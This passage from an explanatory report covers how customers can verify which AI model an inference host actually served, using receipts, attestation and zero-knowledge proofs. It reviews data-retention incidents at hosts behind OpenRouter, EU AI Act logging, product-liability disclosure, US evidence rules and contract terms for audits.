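Besides removing three hosts, OpenRouter withdrew "zero data retention" status, a label for services that do not routinely store prompts and answers, from 125 endpoints. Some of them lost the label only as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of proven violations, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and it notified customers who might have been affected. It is also checking network paths to find out whether hosts forward requests to other companies.

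That last check matters because a privacy label may cover only the company that receives the request. Some hosts resell access to models from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that MiniMax's security software had extracted web addresses from forwarded requests, stored them, and visited some of them. OpenRouter had listed some of those requests as zero-retention. Customers who chose their router and host carefully could still have had data stored by a third company.

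Proofs of inference would have revealed none of this. Copying a prompt does not change the answer, so a host could have produced a valid proof for every stolen request that reached a model. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) notes that some of the stolen login details were in requests that the host rejected before any model ran. Those requests involved no inference to prove. Conversely, a host could have passed all of Dragos's tests while serving a 4-bit model labelled as 8-bit.

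Requiring every company that handled a request to sign a receipt would have helped more, because an honest host's receipts would have shown that it forwarded requests to MiniMax. But a thief would not sign, and a dishonest host could leave the next company out of its receipts. Attested machines with proper encryption limit which software can read a prompt, but only if the host uses them correctly, which Phala did not.

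### Missing records, selective disclosure and refusal

After the incident, MiniMax switched off the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored web addresses from its security logs. It says it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the visits to those addresses. Deletion protects customers whose private links may still work, but it also prevents outsiders from using those entries to check which requests the software affected. Before deleting such entries, a supplier could give a sealed copy to an independent expert or keep keyed hashes of the addresses, so that a customer who supplied a link could still learn whether it had been on the list.

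Some missing records matter more than others. If the host in the hypothetical case loses the random seed, an expert can still feed the host's answer to the promised model and test whether the tokens are plausible choices. If the host loses the batch sizes, the expert has to allow for rounding differences, which makes a 4-bit substitute harder to exclude. If nobody kept the request, the expert can't replay it, so the builder and the insurer, who have the most at stake, should keep their own copies.

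A supplier can also mislead with genuine records. Suppose the builder's software sent the flood claim three times because the first two attempts timed out. The router then has three valid receipts and might show only the one that names the right model. The builder can catch this by comparing that receipt's nonce with its own list of retries. An inclusion proof would not expose the omission, because all three receipts are in the log. An auditor who suspects selective disclosure should ask for every entry from a given period.

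A host could also report replays selectively. It could run the 4-bit version in batches of 200 until one batch has an unusually low failure rate, then submit only that batch. To prevent this, the parties should agree beforehand on the number of runs and a source of random seeds, and disclose every result.

Refusal is the hardest problem, since a customer often has no way to compel a distant supplier. According to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British security think tank, customers may lack both the contractual leverage and the technical visibility to act, while suppliers reasonably argue that they are only one link in a long chain. The insurer has a contract only with the builder, so it can get the host's records only if the builder's contract with the router and the router's contract with the host both require their disclosure. Voluntary disclosure is uneven. By 22 November, for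 example, OpenRouter could link to public statements from three providers but said that others had posted nothing.

A supplier may refuse to share its records because they contain other customers' prompts or details of its security, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean it is hiding misconduct. An independent expert under a confidentiality agreement can address some of these concerns. For a closed model, a zero-knowledge proof could too, although a 6,000-token request would not fit in FlashProve's window.

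If one supplier refuses to produce its records, the other parties can often manage without them. If the router refuses, the builder's copy of the request and the host's receipt show whether the text changed on the way. If the host of an open-weight model refuses, anyone can test its answer against the weights. If the developer of a closed model hosts it and refuses, the customer has little more than statistical tests of the endpoint. The contract should therefore set a deadline for producing each record and state what happens if a supplier misses it, for example that the supplier bears the loss unless it can show that another company caused it.

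## What the law requires suppliers to record and how courts treat it

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires a supplier to prove which model version produced an answer. The AI Act will make some suppliers keep logs, and new EU liability rules will penalise companies that withhold evidence. Both legal systems make it easier to get a signed record accepted as genuine. Suppliers have to settle most other questions about these records in their contracts.

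### Logs under the EU AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Annex III duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). Logging now becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*).

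Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for records of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those records must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the match. The article does not mention model versions, hashes or signatures.

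A provider may still need to log the model version. Replacing the model could be a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change after launch that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, and a log without version names might not reveal it. But appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists model versions among the typical contents of current logs. Such an entry is only a label, and Article 12 does not require the tamper-evident storage that would show whether someone changed it later.

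Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which sells the system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control" (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*; Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*). A router or host that is neither has no such duty. These rules probably wouldn't cover the invented insurer's assistant even in the EU, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

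Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this duty applies to suppliers of inputs as well as the operators of high-risk systems. The amended text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, exempts suppliers of open-source tools but not of open-source general-purpose models. It also lets the EU's AI Office publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

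The written agreement is the most natural place to require receipts or proofs, but Article 25 mentions neither. A host could satisfy Article 25 with documentation and a support contact if the provider needs nothing more to comply.

### Product liability and withheld evidence

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives suppliers a stronger reason to keep evidence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the previous rules. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if nobody proves negligence, and software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects.

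Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. A mistaken insurance payment is none of these, so the insurer would have to rely on its contracts.

Suppose an app tells a diabetic patient to take too much insulin, and she ends up in hospital. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets such as private weights. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help her if the evidence were a list of hashes.

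Three presumptions may then help her:

- If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's introductory recitals include the case of a product that lacks a logging function required by law, so missing Article 12 logs could count against a provider once that article applies.
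- If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption, and a reliable record of the model version could help if the patient blames an unapproved model. The record would not help if the approved model gave the dangerous dose.

The disclosure rule has gaps. If the patient sues only the application builder, the builder can't disclose receipts that only the host has. The builder may also have lawfully deleted its logs after six months, although the patient normally has three years to sue from when she knows of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. It is also uncertain whether a court could order a supplier to generate a new proof. The recitals extend disclosure to documents a company must compile from existing evidence, but running a model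 again goes further than compiling.

If several companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others, and the outcome may depend heavily on whether the host served the promised version.

US federal courts have a narrower rule about lost evidence. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. A supplier that routinely deletes logs on a schedule, before it has reason to expect a lawsuit, will usually avoid that penalty.

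### Seals, timestamps and ledgers in EU law

The EU's eIDAS Regulation decides how much weight a signed record starts with. It calls a company's digital signature an electronic seal. A court can't refuse to consider a seal or timestamp merely because it is electronic, and it must give "qualified" ones more credit:

| Qualified record | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| Seal | The data are intact and come from the named source |
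| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data are intact |
| Ledger (added in 2024) | The entries are intact and in the correct chronological order |

A qualified seal needs a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider. A key that a program generates inside a TEE would not normally meet these conditions, so an ordinary AI receipt gets only the basic protection. A supplier's tamper-evident log is not a qualified ledger unless a qualified provider runs it.

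A supplier can cover every receipt in its log by buying one qualified timestamp an hour for the log's root, instead of one for every answer. That takes 8,760 timestamps a year, however many receipts the log contains.

None of these presumptions covers whether the contents are true, so a receipt with a qualified seal can still name the wrong model.

### Authenticating records in US courts

In US federal courts, a party that offers a record usually needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims. Since December 2017, two rules have let a written certification replace a witness for this purpose. Rule 902(13) covers a record generated by an electronic process, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies the copy using digital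 identification, which usually means comparing hashes. In both cases, the party offering the record must give the other side notice and a fair chance to inspect the record and challenge the certification.

A host's engineer could use Rule 902(13) to certify how the signing service produced a receipt. If the host refuses to help, the customer's expert could certify the program that checked the signature. Rule 902(14) is better suited to saved prompts and answers. The expert hashes the file on the builder's server and the copy made for the court, and certifies that the hashes match. The file could still have been edited before it was copied, but checking it against a hash in the host's receipt can rule that out.

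According to a draft note in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), Rule 902(13) covers only authenticity and does not assure reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes criticism that the older Rule 901(b)(9), which also covers the output of a process or system, confuses authenticity with reliability.

### Proposed Rule 707

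Proposed Rule 707 would apply the tests for human experts, including sufficient data and reliable methods, to AI output that resembles expert opinion but comes without an expert. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. No current rule squarely prevents such testimony.

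Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. After public comment, the advisory committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance it and revised the draft. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as slowly moving toward shelving the project.

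Critics of the rule disagree about whether it addresses a real problem. The American Bar Association considers it redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover complex computer analysis (LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026)). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

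Rule 707 would affect few disputes about model identity even if it took effect. The insurer would offer the assistant's approval to show what the assistant decided, not as an expert opinion that the decision was right. A program that checks a signature or a zero-knowledge proof follows fixed rules and probably falls outside the draft's definition of AI. The rule would be more likely to cover software that uses a language model to find the faulty component, since its conclusion resembles an expert's.

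The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes, and the draft's definition of generative AI includes text. A party that challenged a chat transcript as an AI fabrication would first need evidence to support the claim. The other side would then have to show that the transcript was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. A customer with a valid receipt could meet that standard much more easily than one with a screenshot.

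### Authenticity, reliability and liability

A genuine record can be wrong, and a correct record may not determine who pays. The methods help with these questions to different degrees:

| Evidence | Authenticity: is the record genuine? | Reliability: does it identify the right model? | Liability: who has to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | Strong, if the signing key was secure | Weak, because the signer can name the wrong model | Shows who made which statement |
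| Attestation with a receipt | Strong, if the chip's protection held | Strong, if it covers the weights and the answer | Can show a broken promise about the version |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Ties the text to a commitment, but does not identify the sender | Strong for the tokens it checks | Can show that the supplier kept its promise about the version |

Whether the answer was reliable is a separate question. To show that a model rarely misreads insurance policies, for example, a party needs test results on similar policies.

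An expert who presents a proof in a US court would also have to defend the method. Judges often ask whether a method has a known error rate and whether specialists generally accept it. Designers of zero-knowledge proofs can calculate the error rate of the protocol, though not of the software. General acceptance is harder to show, because the systems are still research prototypes. Attestation is already in commercial use, but nobody can give a comparable figure for the chance that someone has broken a particular chip.

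It is unclear whether any court or arbitrator has ruled on a receipt, an attestation or a proof as evidence of which model wrote an answer. Furman's summary of the committee's three years of work on AI evidence mentions no such dispute. Arbitrations are usually private, so an arbitrator could have ruled on such evidence without outsiders hearing of it.

### Contract terms that make the evidence usable

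With so little law on the subject, suppliers should agree on the evidence before a dispute. A contract between a builder and a host could include these terms:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Named commitment | The host serves only the version with the commitment printed in the contract, and names that commitment in a signed receipt for every answer |
| Retention period | The host keeps receipts, exact texts, seeds and settings for ten years, and longer if a dispute is under way |
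| Duty to prove on challenge | Within ten working days, the host supplies a valid proof or everything an expert needs for a re-run |
| Agreed verifier | A named expert uses a specified version of the checking software, and the result is binding on which model ran |
| Consequence of failure | If the evidence is late, missing or invalid, the parties presume that another model wrote the answer unless the host shows otherwise |

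A router that sits between the two has to accept the same terms and pass them on to the host.

Ten years matches the usual outer limit for claims under the Product Liability Directive. At the storage price assumed earlier, keeping the receipts and text of a billion exchanges for that long would cost about $21,000. Privacy law may require a supplier to delete personal data sooner, so the contract should say which party keeps the text and what the other party keeps instead, such as a salted hash.

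The duty to prove needs a fallback because some requests are too long for current proof systems. The contract should also set who pays for a check. The challenger could pay if the check passes and the host if it fails, which would discourage pointless challenges. The agreed verifier should decide only the technical question, using a tolerance for rounding errors set in advance in the contract. A judge or arbitrator can then decide what caused the loss and who bears it.

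The hardest term to set is what the host owes after a failed proof. A refund is far too small. At $5 per million tokens, the insurer would get back three cents for a 6,000-token request that cost it $18,000. A very large fixed payment may be unenforceable, because courts in the US and England can refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. The host would argue that the penalty of over $50 in the earlier example of random challenges is out of proportion, since it is more than a thousand times what the host saves on one substitution. The builder could instead make the host pay for a wider audit after a failed proof, refund every answer that the audit finds was substituted, and compensate the builder for losses those answers caused, up to an agreed limit. An honest host that lost one record would then pay for an audit, which is much less than a host that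 cheated routinely would owe.
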